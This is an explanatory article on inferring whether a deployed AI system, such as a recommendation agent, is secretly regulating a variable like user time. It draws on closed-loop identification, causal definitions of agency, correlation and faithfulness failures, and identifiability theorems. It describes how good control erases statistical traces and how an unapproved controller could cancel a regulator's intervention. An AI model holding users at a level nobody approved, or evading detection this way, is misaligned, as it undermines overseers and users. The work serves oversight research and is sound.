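# Detecting hidden feedback control in deployed AI systems from observational data

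## What would it mean for an AI system to be a hidden feedback controller?

A feedback controller is a device or program that measures some quantity, compares it with a target value and acts to shrink the difference. Thermostats, cruise controls and the physiology that keeps a mammal's body temperature steady all work this way. A deployed AI system may control some feature of its surroundings in the same way, either because its designers built it to or because training happened to produce that behaviour. In the latter case, the target may not appear in any document, setting or line of code. A regulator, auditor or researcher without access to the system's internals has only records of what the system did and what happened around it. Control engineers have long studied a closely related problem called closed-loop identification, which means inferring the parts of a feedback loop from data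 gathered while the loop runs.

### The loop

A room thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the number on its dial and turns the heating up when the room is too cold. As the room warms, the thermostat turns the heating down. The heating and the temperature affect each other, so they form a closed loop. The thermostat is the controller, and the heater, walls, windows and air are its environment, which engineers call the plant. Temperature is the monitored variable, and the number on the dial is the setpoint. Cold weather is a disturbance, meaning an influence on the temperature other than the thermostat's own action.

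The term "closed loop" has another use in debates about AI. The essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* applies it mainly to systems that improve themselves without a human in the training process. The loops discussed here don't require self-improvement, so even an ordinary thermostat qualifies.

An invented case will serve as the running example. A company runs a recommendation agent inside an app. Let y(t) be the average time users spend in the app on day t, in minutes above or below a baseline of 40, so that y = 3 means 43 minutes. Let u(t) be the agent's action: how strongly it favours gripping content that day, compared with its usual mix. Two equations describe the loop:

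y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + 0.5 u(t−1) + e(t)

u(t) = K(r − y(t)) + v(t), with K = 1.2

The upper equation describes the environment, which here is mostly the users. The 0.9 represents habit, with nine tenths of yesterday's departure from the baseline carrying over to today. The 0.5 is the action effect, b, so one extra unit of gripping content adds half a minute the next day. The disturbance e(t) covers holidays, news and rival apps. It averages zero, has variance 1 and is independent from one day to the next.

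The lower equation describes the agent, which pushes y toward the setpoint r. Unless stated otherwise, r = 0, which corresponds to the 40-minute baseline. The gain K is how strongly the agent responds to the gap between r and y. The term v(t), called a probe, is any variation in the action that does not depend on y, such as random exploration by the agent or a change that an experimenter adds on purpose.

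With r and v at zero, putting the agent's equation into the environment's gives

y(t) = (0.9 − 0.5 × 1.2) y(t−1) + e(t) = 0.3 y(t−1) + e(t).

Suppose a public holiday pushes usage up by ten minutes. The agent responds with u = −12, a much duller feed, and the next day's excess is 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 3 minutes, before any new disturbance. A day later it is 0.9. If the agent did nothing, the excess would be 9 minutes, then 8.1, and about five of the original ten minutes would remain after a week. In the long run, the agent cuts the variance of y from 5.26 to 1.10, so a typical departure shrinks from 2.3 minutes to just over one.

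### Four claims inside one phrase

Someone who suspects this agent might say that it "is correcting deviations" in the time people spend. This can mean any of the following, and each meaning requires quite different evidence.

1. Reaction: the system responds to y, so K is not zero.
2. Influence: the system's actions move y, so b is not zero.
3. Opposition: response and effect together work against deviations, so the product bK is positive.
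4. Adaptation: the system would change its behaviour to go on opposing deviations if its actions had different effects.

Reaction and influence are independent. An agent might read session lengths and pick shorter clips for people who have been watching for an hour. If clip length doesn't affect how long anyone stays, the agent reacts to y without influencing it. Another agent might push gripping content every Friday on a fixed schedule, which influences y without reacting to it. Neither agent closes the feedback loop. Opposition requires both reaction and influence, with the right combination of signs (K and b may both be negative, since the sign of their product is what matters).

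In the running example, the share of a deviation that survives to the next day depends on that product. With b fixed at 0.5, the share is 0.9 − 0.5K.

| Gain K | Share carried over | Fate of a ten-minute jump | Long-run variance of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 3 minutes after one day, 0.9 after two | 1.10 |
| 0 | 0.9 | half gone after about a week | 5.26 |
| −0.1 | 0.95 | half gone after about two weeks | 10.3 |
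| −0.4 | 1.1 | doubles in about a week | grows without limit |
| 4 | −1.1 | swings to −11 minutes, then to +12.1 | grows without limit |

The rows with negative K describe self-reinforcing loops, in which the agent responds to a rise in usage with more gripping content, so usage rises further or falls back more slowly. Most writing on "feedback loops" in machine learning is about this kind. For example, a recommender shows more of some topic, people click on it more because they see it more, the clicks enter the next round of training data, and the recommender then shows the topic even more. Because these loops drive a variable away from its earlier value, they tend to leave a much more noticeable trace than correcting loops, which hold the variable in place.

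"Correcting" a deviation here means pushing against it, which does not always reduce it. In the bottom row, bK is positive, so the agent does push against every deviation, but so hard that each correction overshoots by more than the original error.

### Adaptation and the causal definition of an agent

Now suppose users tire of gripping content and begin to leave when they see too much of it, so that b changes from 0.5 to −0.5. If the agent keeps K = 1.2, the carried-over share becomes 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, and every deviation grows by half each day. If it reverses its response to K = −1.2, the share returns to 0.3 and the agent regains control. An agent that would keep K fixed and one that would reverse it behave identically before the change.

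Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this difference to define an agent in *Discovering Agents*, and present theirs as the first formal causal definition. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, if those actions had different effects. They contrast a firm, which would set different prices if its customers became more price-sensitive, with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow very well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

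Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can run left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so running right is best. If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, and the mouse can learn this, it should start running left. To express this, Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a "mechanism variable", which describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mouse's decision rule is one mechanism and the slipperiness of the ice is another. An arrow from the ice's mechanism to the decision rule means that the rule adapts to the ice.

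A further test distinguishes ends from means. The experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, its position was only a means. For the recommendation agent, the mechanism of y consists of the numbers 0.9 and 0.5, and the agent's mechanism consists of K and r. An experimenter would change the 0.5, give the agent time to detect the change, and see whether K changes. To learn whether daily time is an end or a means to advertising revenue, the experimenter would cut the link between time and revenue and repeat the test.

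By this standard, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the same way, since the training process adapts but the frozen policy it produces generally does not. A deployed recommender that its owner retrains every week on fresh logs may therefore fail the test over three days but pass it over three months.

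The procedure provably recovers the correct diagram, but only under demanding assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can set any mechanism at will. It also requires experimental data. An outsider who has only records would need to discover agents from observational data, which Kenton and colleagues leave to future work.

The later paper *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no definition with a score. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. A mouse that runs toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. The score is also zero for any goal that the system cannot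 affect, so the measure includes the influence claim. In one of the paper's motivating cases, which is close to the running example, someone suspects that a content recommender is shaping users' preferences but has no clear idea how. However, the score does not detect adaptation, since it rates behaviour only in the circumstances that occur. Computing it also requires running alternative policies in the environment, so passive records are not enough here either.

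Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any system that performs close to the optimum across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their theorem doesn't cover tasks in which the system's decisions affect the outcome by changing the environment, which include every closed loop. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with an extension to sequential problems of this kind. If results like these carry over to the recommendation agent, then an agent that adapts widely must hold something equivalent to the value of b, and in principle one could look for it inside the system. Opposition alone doesn't require this, because a fixed K of 1.2 is a single number that happens to have the right sign.

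Other authors doubt that there are goals to find. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that even a broken thermostat, stuck on an output of 20 degrees, can be described as having the goal of 20 degrees. On their account, whether a system counts as an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary, which causal variables the observer picks, and what counts as a meaningful goal or adaptation. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that the same behaviour fits goals of different granularity. A mouse that runs toward cheese may be after this cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger. Similarly, an agent that seems to hold daily time steady may instead be holding steady the number of sessions or the number of advertisements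 seen. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, make a related point formally. If any goal is allowed, including complete indifference, then every variable counts as an agent, so they call agency non-trivial only when the behaviour differs between at least two contexts.

These objections are stronger against a general search for "agents" than against a narrower inquiry. Once an investigator has specified y and u and decided whether retraining is part of the system, the signs of K, b and bK are matters of fact, at least to the extent that the equations describe the system well. Whether K would change if b did is also a matter of fact, though harder to determine. The answer still depends on the choice of y, and an investigator who picks the wrong variable may miss a controller that is there.

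### Declared control, unintended control and environments that settle by themselves

Some AI systems are openly controllers. Advertisers who buy space in online auctions usually want a budget to last the whole day, and budget-pacing software spreads out the spending for them. According to *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025), such a system sets a spending plan, monitors actual spending and continuously corrects deviations in near real time. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes the usual mechanism, in which the controller raises its bids to win more auctions when spending lags behind the plan and lowers them when spending runs ahead. The documentation names every part of this loop, and the engineers who chose the gains have a record of them. Spending is y, the bid is u and the plan is r.

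An unintended controller has the same structure as an intended one, but nobody has documented it. The company in the running example might train its agent only to maximise subscription renewals. If people who use the app much less than 40 minutes a day tend to cancel, and people who use it much more burn out and delete it, the policy that earns the most renewals may be one that holds usage near 40 minutes, even though no engineer specified that number. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, notes a similar contrast: in an industrial controller the reference value may be a dial that an operator sets, while in an organism it is somewhere inside and can be hard to discover.

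Kenton and colleagues analyse a case close to this. Critics have argued that recommenders nudge people toward extreme views because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal tried to remove this incentive by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this works depends on where the user model comes from. If its builders fit it to past click data, as is common, then a change in how people respond to recommended content alters the predicted clicks, and through them the recommender's policy. The system adapts to the way its content changes people, which by their definition makes its influence goal-directed. The analysis is theoretical and does not measure a working product, and the recommender it describes influences opinions without holding them at a fixed level. It does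 show how a training set-up meant to rule out control over users could bring it back.

An unintended controller can also consist of several programs. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a common design in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts their reward. Together they act as if they were maximising the reward, though neither does so alone. A ranking model and a notification model could similarly share control of daily time.

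Some environments are stable without a controller. In the running example, usage drifts back to 40 minutes even with K = 0, because habits fade by a tenth each day. *A Matter of Time* (2026) observes that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, and argues that stability alone is too permissive a test of agency. Kennaway excludes such cases by requiring that a control system draw on a source of energy to hold its variable actively. This rules out a nail that keeps a plank in place and a bowl that returns a ball to its lowest point. He adds that a steady push leaves the ball displaced, whereas the controller in his simulation eventually cancels a steady push completely, because it keeps adjusting its output as long as any error remains.

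That last difference is not a reliable test. The recommendation agent responds only in proportion to the current gap, so under a steady push part of the displacement remains, much as it does with the bowl. An environment with no agent that carried over 0.3 of each deviation would produce the same record of y as the agent and its users produce together, so the two explanations are observationally equivalent on that record.

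How much stability counts as regulation also depends on the observer. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines regulation relative to a "good set", a range of acceptable states such as 19 to 25 degrees for a room, and insists that the observer, not the system, supplies this range. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, the recommendation agent keeps usage within two minutes of the baseline on about 94% of days, against 62% with K = 0. If the range is widened to five minutes, usage stays inside it 97% of the time even without a controller. An observer using the wider range could easily credit an agent with stability that was due to habit.

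### Why an overseer would want to know

A controller counteracts interventions, including well-meant ones. Suppose a regulator requires the app to show a daily reminder to take a break, and the reminder by itself cuts each day's use by one minute. With K = 0, the effect builds up through habit until usage settles ten minutes lower. With the agent running, usage settles only 1.4 minutes lower, because the agent responds to the drop by showing more gripping content. Anyone judging the policy by usage figures would conclude that reminders barely work, and could not tell from those figures that the sensible response would be to change the agent.

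Knowing that a controller is present also helps to predict what the system will do when conditions change, though there are limits to what its observed behaviour can reveal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has correctly learned the effect of each treatment on its patients. Two internal models can fit everything an observer has seen and yet favour opposite treatments once patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper shows that, in general, observed behaviour narrows the range of what a system might do in a new environment but doesn't determine it. Similarly, an observer may not know whether the recommendation agent would keep K = 1.2 after its content began to drive people away. If it did, it would lose control of usage in a way that everyone would notice. If it instead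 found the new direction to push in, it would keep control of usage, which should worry an overseer more if nobody had approved the level it was holding.

The engineers who developed closed-loop identification mostly wanted to learn the environment, for instance how a chemical reactor responds to heat. They had to do it with a controller running because switching it off would have been dangerous or expensive. The controller was a nuisance that contaminated the data, but they often knew how it worked because they or their colleagues had designed it. An outsider studying a deployed AI system wants to find K and r, which those engineers could often read off a specification sheet, and usually has to work out b at the same time. The task is also harder because good control can wipe out the correlation between an action and the variable it holds steady, which is Kennaway's main subject.

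## Why does successful control hide from ordinary statistics?

An investigator with records of an AI system would probably start by checking which variables rise and fall together. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1, when one variable always falls as the other rises, through 0, when they have no straight-line relationship, to 1. In a loop with a good controller, correlations can be close to 0 where one variable directly affects another and close to −1 or 1 where it doesn't.

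### Kennaway's simulation

The clearest demonstration is a loop that Kennaway simulated, in which the action and the disturbance simply add up to the monitored variable:

y = u + e

The controller changes its action at a rate proportional to the gap between y and the setpoint. Engineers call this an integrating controller, because its action is a running total of past gaps. With a setpoint of zero and a gain of 100, its rule is

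rate of change of u = −100 y

The disturbance varied smoothly, and its values more than one second apart were unrelated. The controller responded in about a hundredth of a second. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the standard deviation of y (its typical distance from zero) was 23.2 times smaller than that of the disturbance, so control was good. The correlations were as follows.

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
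|---|---|---|
| Action and monitored variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and monitored variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Action and disturbance | No, only by way of y | −0.999 |

Unrelated signals this smooth can correlate slightly by chance, so Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero.

The correlation between the action u and the disturbance e is −0.999 because the controller holds y near zero. Since y is the sum of u and e, u has to be close to −e at every moment, even though the controller has no measurement of e.

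The 0.002 comes from the integration. Because y is proportional to the rate of change of u, the correlation between u and y is the correlation between u and its own rate of change. Kennaway proves that this correlation is zero in the long run for any bounded signal. Whenever the signal rises through a level, it must later fall back through it, so the positive and negative rates of change cancel.

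The disturbance equals y − u, and u does not correlate with y, so the covariance between the disturbance and y is just the variance of y. Their correlation is therefore the standard deviation of y divided by that of the disturbance, which is 1/23.2, or 0.043. It measures how much of the disturbance gets past the controller, and doubling the gain would roughly halve it. Because u and y are uncorrelated, the squares of 0.043 and 0.999 also add up to one, and the action absorbs whatever part of the disturbance does not reach y.

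The recommendation agent in the running example does not integrate. With no probe, its action is always −1.2 times the day's usage, so the two correlate at −1 and an investigator would easily notice the connection. The correlation between today's action and tomorrow's usage is misleading. It is −0.3 even though gripping content raises tomorrow's usage, because the agent shows more of that content when usage is low, and a low day tends to lead to another low day. Someone who took this correlation at face value would conclude that gripping content reduces usage.

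### Unmeasured and fast disturbances

An analyst with complete records could still uncover the link in Kennaway's loop by adding the action to the disturbance, since the sum is exactly y. In practice, nobody can record every influence on a variable, so Kennaway split the disturbance into a measured part and an unmeasured part that made up a tenth of the variance. The sum of the action and the measured part then correlated with y at only 0.132.

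The unmeasured tenth of the disturbance is large compared with what the controller leaves in y, with a standard deviation of 0.318 against 0.046. The analyst's sum therefore follows the unmeasured part, with its sign reversed, at a correlation of −0.990. Better control makes the problem worse, because it shrinks y further but not the unmeasured part. The mirror-image relationship between action and disturbance is affected much less, and the action still correlates with the measured part at −0.947.

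Kennaway also tested disturbances that were too fast for the controller. He cut the gain to 1, so the controller took about a second to respond, and made the disturbance change within a tenth of a second. Most of the disturbance then reached y, so the disturbance and y correlated strongly, and the action mirrored the disturbance less closely. The correlation between the action and y was still zero, because y is proportional to the action's rate of change. In the variants with a moving setpoint or an unmeasured part of the disturbance, the action correlated with no other variable. A missing correlation between an action and its target therefore doesn't show that control is succeeding, because it also appears when control is failing.

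### Slow servers with ordinary queues

This problem also occurs in data centres, where a program called a dispatcher often sends each incoming job to the server with the shortest queue. If one server slows down without failing, an operator would expect its queue to grow, and monitoring software commonly raises an alarm when a server's average queue gets too long.

Xu and Mendelson (2024), in *Learning Service Slowdown using Observational Data*, explain why a slow server may go undetected. Its queue grows at first, but the dispatcher then sends that server fewer jobs, and the queues even out again. They call this "adaptive information erasure". They prove that as the load approaches the system's capacity, a broad class of tests that summarise each server's queue separately loses all power to detect whether there is a slow server and identify which one it is, regardless of the size of the slowdown.

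A slow server can still be detected from its share of the jobs. In the long run, a server can receive jobs only as fast as it finishes them, so near full capacity, a server running at 40% of normal speed gets 40% as many jobs as a healthy one. In a group of ten with one slow server, that is about 4% of all jobs, compared with nearly 11% for each of the others. Xu and Mendelson's data contained only queue lengths, so they worked out from each snapshot where the dispatcher would have sent the next job. A test based on these hypothetical choices becomes reliable as samples accumulate. In their simulations of ten servers at 95% load, a test based on the queue lengths themselves was usually worse but still somewhat useful, so at realistic loads the dispatcher removes only part of the evidence from the queue lengths.

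In the terms of the running example, the slowdown is the disturbance, the difference between queues is y, and the routing is the action. As in Kennaway's simulation, the disturbance has little visible effect on y and a clear effect on the action. Xu and Mendelson suggest that hospital emergency departments may work similarly. Crowded departments divert ambulances to less crowded ones, so a well-run department can look as congested as a badly run one, and the number of diverted patients it takes in is a better indicator of its performance.

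This is a good reason for an overseer of an AI system to ask for logs of actions as well as outcomes. But the method does not transfer directly, because Xu and Mendelson know the dispatcher's rule and that it balances queues, whereas an outsider studying a recommendation agent is trying to establish whether any such rule exists. Xu and Mendelson also point out that routing would be uninformative in a system that doesn't adapt.

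### The faithfulness assumption

Causal discovery tries to infer a diagram of causes and effects from data. Many of its methods assume faithfulness, which Kennaway sums up as "no causation without correlation". More exactly, variables can be statistically independent, either outright or after accounting for other variables, only if the arrows in the diagram force them to be. If one variable affects another along two paths, faithfulness rules out the two effects cancelling.

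Controllers do not get their gains at random, so the usual argument for dismissing exact cancellation as a coincidence does not apply to them. That argument treats the strengths of the effects as random draws from a continuous range, which would cancel exactly with probability zero. In the running example, today's usage affects tomorrow's both through habit (0.9) and through the agent's response (−0.5K). At K = 1.8 these cancel, and tomorrow's usage equals tomorrow's disturbance. Today's action then has no correlation with usage on any later day, though it directly affects tomorrow's.

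A gain drawn at random would never be exactly 1.8, but 1.8 is also the gain that makes usage steadiest, with a variance of 1.00 compared with 1.10 at K = 1.2. Any design or training process that rewards steady usage therefore pushes the agent toward the one gain at which faithfulness fails. Even a gain near 1.8 makes the relationship hard to detect. At K = 1.7, the correlation between today's action and tomorrow's usage is −0.05, which would take about 1,500 days of records to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. Ni (2026) notes more generally in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that guarantees for finite samples often require the relevant associations to stay some distance from zero.

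*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) describes cancellation as a long-standing obstacle for causal discovery. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that many natural systems contain buffering and stabilising pathways that cancel out, which leads algorithms to delete real causal links. It proposes relying mainly on experiments that fix a variable from outside, which need only a milder assumption.

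Some methods try to detect from the data that faithfulness has failed, but Kennaway argues that they cannot work on his examples. The data from each of his control systems are faithful to some causal diagram, but not to the true one, so an algorithm can return a wrong answer without warning.

Systems without a controller can cause the same problem. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, discuss a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Widening the drain lets more water out at first. The water level then falls, which lowers the pressure at the drain and reduces the outflow until it equals the inflow again. Once the bath has settled, the outflow does not depend on the size of the drain. In an earlier simulation, which Blom and Mooij cite, Dash ran a standard discovery algorithm on data from settled baths. The resulting diagram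 had arrows from outflow to pressure and from pressure to water level, the reverse of the physical order. Blom and Mooij suggest that a similar effect might explain why algorithms have reported some links backwards in a well-known set of protein measurements, but they doubt that the data are rich enough to tell. Kennaway does not count the bathtub as a control system, so a missing correlation cannot by itself show that a controller is present.

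### Can lags, cyclic models or known mechanisms help?

One reply to Kennaway is that correlations between simultaneous values don't capture the order of events. His own simulation partly supports this. At his time step of a thousandth of a second, the controller's rule makes each change in the action equal to −0.1 times the current y. The correlation between y and the next change in the action is therefore −1, a link that ordinary correlation doesn't detect.

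This works only if the records are frequent and precise enough. If the same simulation were sampled once a second, the correlation between y and the next change in the action would almost vanish, because disturbances a second apart are unrelated. Kennaway found a similar effect in a capacitor, where the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. When he sampled a randomly varying voltage and its current at intervals so long that successive voltages were unrelated, nearly all the information linking voltage and current disappeared, including kinds that correlation cannot detect. An AI system that adjusts its output every minute could be just as hard to recognise in a file of daily averages. Checking for lagged correlations does not help either in the running example at K = 1.8, where today's action is uncorrelated with usage on any later day.

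Recent benchmarks give mixed evidence. Ziletti (2026), in *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes*, tested how well eight methods could find the direct causes of a target, such as product quality, in simulated factories. In some factories, an integrating controller held one of those causes near its setpoint. Three of the better methods did about as well with the controller on as off. One was PCMCI+, which looks for links between variables at different times after accounting for other variables.

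This is encouraging for engineers who want to know what affects their product, but it only weakly tests whether anyone could find a hidden controller. Ziletti never includes the controller's action among the candidate causes. When the controller is on, the benchmark also leaves out the disturbance acting on the controlled variable, because the loop cancels its effect and the data may show no dependence. The test therefore omits the links that an outsider would find hardest to detect.

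*Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels* (2026) tested PCMCI+ and a newer method on a simulated chemical process with interacting control loops for liquid level and acidity. Each method analysed 50 datasets of 1,000 points in each of two operating modes. Both rarely or never detected some of the causal links, which the paper attributes to a lack of identifiability in those parts of the process.

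Another reply is to use models that allow causal loops. Ni reviews several, which let an analyst learn more but require further assumptions. Methods based on patterns of independence still require a form of faithfulness, and they usually narrow the possibilities only to a family of diagrams. Other methods use the shape of the noise. If each variable has its own independent source of noise, and none of these follows a bell curve, an analyst can recover the strengths of the links in a stable system whose loops do not overlap. But if the recommendation agent's action is a fixed multiple of y, it has no noise of its own, so this approach would need some chance variation in the action, in effect a probe. Ni also shows that systems which adjust at different speeds can settle into the same equilibrium distribution, so an analyst may not be able to tell from snapshots of settled systems how they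 reached it.

Knowing the mechanism helps more. Blom and Mooij prove that if an analyst knows the structure of a system's equations and deliberately alters one of them, certain results show that the system can cancel a lasting change. In the bathtub, for example, widening the drain leaves the settled outflow unchanged. Kennaway recommends a test from William T. Powers based on the same idea, in which the analyst disturbs a variable and checks whether it stays the same. Both methods require an intervention, so passive records alone are not enough.

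### What a naive estimate of the action's effect returns

Feedback also distorts estimates of an effect's size. A common method splits the records into cycles of different lengths, such as weekly and yearly rhythms in app use, and measures how strongly y moves with u at each frequency. This gives the action's effect only when there is no feedback.

Let G be the true effect of the action on y at some frequency, and K the controller's response at that frequency. Both are complex numbers, which can express a delay as well as a strength. Here e stands for everything that the disturbance contributes to y at that frequency, including what habit carries over. With the setpoint at zero,

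y = G u + e

u = −K y + v

Substituting each equation into the other gives

u = (v − K e) / (1 + GK)

y = (G v + e) / (1 + GK)

The naive estimate multiplies y by the complex conjugate of u, averages the result over many stretches of the record, and divides by the average power of u. The probe and the disturbance are independent, so products of v and e average to zero. The factor 1 + GK contributes equally to the top and the bottom and cancels. If S_v is the power of the probe, S_e the power of the disturbance and K* the complex conjugate of K, what remains is

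estimate = (G S_v − K* S_e) / (S_v + |K|² S_e)

Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* gives the same limit, apart from a misprinted minus sign in the denominator. More data brings the estimate closer to this limit, not to G.

Suppose that G = 1, K = 4 and S_e = 1.

| Probe power S_v | Share of the action's power due to the probe | Estimate (true effect: 1) |
|---|---|---|
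| 0 | 0% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 |
| 16 | 50% | 0.375 |
| 160 | 91% | 0.886 |
| 384 | 96% | 0.95 |

The estimate is a weighted average of the true effect, G, and −1/K. The weight on G is the share of the action's power that comes from the probe, and the weight on −1/K is the remaining share. In this example, the two terms cancel when the probe supplies a fifth of the power, so the estimate is zero even though the effect is real. To bring the estimate within 5% of the true effect, the probe has to supply 96% of the power, which leaves little of the controller's ordinary behaviour in the record.

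With no probe, the analyst measures minus the inverse of the controller. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) describes this as a known trap and credits several earlier authors with pointing it out. In the running example, the naive estimate is −1/1.2, or −0.83 minutes per unit of gripping content, at every frequency. If the agent stopped reacting, a lasting one-unit increase would actually raise daily usage by five minutes.

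An engineer who wanted G would consider this result a failure. An outsider looking for a hidden controller could use −1/K, but would first have to know that the estimate represented it. At a single frequency, an estimate of 0.375 could equally come from an action with a true effect of 0.375 and no feedback, or from an action with a true effect of 1 when the system has a feedback gain of 4 and half of the action's power comes from chance variation. Gustavsson and colleagues show that methods that build in the order of cause and effect can sometimes separate the environment from the controller, depending on what the analyst assumes about the system and how its actions varied while the data were collected.

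## When do passive records determine what the AI system and its environment each contribute?

Prediction-error identification uses the order of cause and effect. It predicts each day's usage from the usage and actions of earlier days, and chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared prediction errors. In the running example, each day's disturbance arrives after the previous day's action, so feedback does not bias this estimate, although it does bias the frequency-based one. The method still fails on the recommendation agent because many sets of coefficients predict equally well.

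### Two explanations of the same records

With no probe and a setpoint of zero, the agent's rule is u(t) = −K y(t). On every day in the record, therefore,

u(t−1) + K y(t−1) = 0

An analyst can multiply this zero by any number c and add it to the environment's equation without changing a single prediction:

y(t) = (0.9 + cK) y(t−1) + (0.5 + c) u(t−1) + e(t)

Gustavsson and colleagues give this derivation for any system of the same form. With K = 1.2, each value of c describes a different population of users.

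| c | Share carried over by habit | Action effect b | What remains of a ten-minute jump the next day, with the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 minutes |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 minutes |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 12 minutes, and growing |
| −1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −3 minutes |

While the agent runs, every row gives y(t) = 0.3 y(t−1) + e(t), with the same disturbance on each day. In the row with c = −0.5, usage returns to the baseline by itself, and the agent keeps adjusting the feed in response to usage even though the feed does not affect it. So even ten more years of records would not distinguish an AI that corrects deviations from one that reacts to a variable that corrects itself. Of the four claims an investigator might make about the agent, the records support reaction, since the action is always −1.2 times usage, but leave influence and opposition open.

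Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing the controller does not help. The records already show K, and all the rival explanations share its value. If a is the share that habit carries over, the records give only one equation, a − 1.2b = 0.3, for the two unknowns a and b.

Knowing something about the users helps because, as Gustavsson and colleagues note, b becomes identifiable once a is known. Here b = (a − 0.3)/1.2, so the agent's content raises usage exactly when habit alone would carry over more than 0.3 of a deviation. If an investigator could show from another source, such as a similar app without an agent, that habit carries over at least half of a deviation, they could conclude that b is at least 0.17.

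Suppose each day is a point on the floor of a room, with usage measured along one wall and the action along the other, and the next day's usage is a height above that point. Estimating a and b means fitting a flat sheet to the heights. If the points are spread over the floor, only one sheet fits. The agent's points all lie on a single line, so the sheet can pivot around it and fit equally well at many angles. *Data-driven control of continuous-time systems* (2025) proves the general result that, for systems without disturbances, the data determine the system if and only if the state and action records together span every direction.

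### Identifiable models and informative data

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, under stated assumptions. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009), in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, describe how engineers came to divide this idea in two. Until the late 1970s, the usual definition asked whether estimates converge to the true parameter values. That makes sense only if the analyst's family of models includes the true system, which it may not. In the 1980s, two separate requirements replaced it:

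- A model structure is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters describe the same model.
- Data are informative if no two different models in the chosen family could have produced them.

An analyst can violate the first requirement just by writing the model badly. Suppose the analyst splits b into two unknown factors, one for how much gripping content raises attention and one for how much attention raises usage. Only their product affects usage, so doubling one factor and halving the other gives the same model, and no data on u and y could separate them.

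The running example meets the first requirement but not the second. The pairs (0.9, 0.5) and (0.3, 0) describe different models, which would predict different usage if the action varied independently of y, but it never does in these records.

Whether data are informative also depends on the family of models. The agent's records are uninformative if both a and b are free, but informative if the analyst fixes a at 0.9 and leaves b free. Bazanella and colleagues stress that the user chooses the family.

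### Why a more complex controller is easier to detect

Suppose the agent responds to the average of the last two days, so that

u(t) = −0.6 y(t) − 0.6 y(t−1)

The expression that always equals zero is now u(t−1) + 0.6 y(t−1) + 0.6 y(t−2). Adding c times this to the environment's equation gives

y(t) = (0.9 + 0.6c) y(t−1) + 0.6c y(t−2) + (0.5 + c) u(t−1) + e(t)

If the analyst's model lets only yesterday's usage affect today's, the coefficient on y(t−2) must be zero. This forces c to be zero, so the records determine both 0.9 and 0.5. Any rival explanation would have to reproduce the agent's two-day reaction inside the environment, which is impossible when the environment has only a one-day memory.

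*Identification and the information matrix* (Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues, 2009) turns this into an exact condition for a common family of models, ARMAX (autoregressive moving average with exogenous input). In these models, y(t) depends on its own last n_a values, the last n_b actions, the current disturbance and the last n_c disturbances. The running example has n_a = n_b = 1 and n_c = 0.

The controller also has two lengths. It computes its action from the current gap between setpoint and y, the gaps at up to n_x earlier steps, and its own actions at up to n_y earlier steps. With the setpoint at zero, Gevers and colleagues prove that the records are informative without any probe if and only if

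max(n_x − n_a, n_y − n_b) ≥ 0

The controller must therefore use values of y or of the actions from at least as far back as the environment does. The original agent has n_x = n_y = 0, so the maximum is −1 and the condition fails. The two-day agent has n_x = 1, so the maximum is 0 and the condition holds. The theorem does not cover exceptional parameter values at which part of the loop's behaviour exactly cancels part of the disturbance's.

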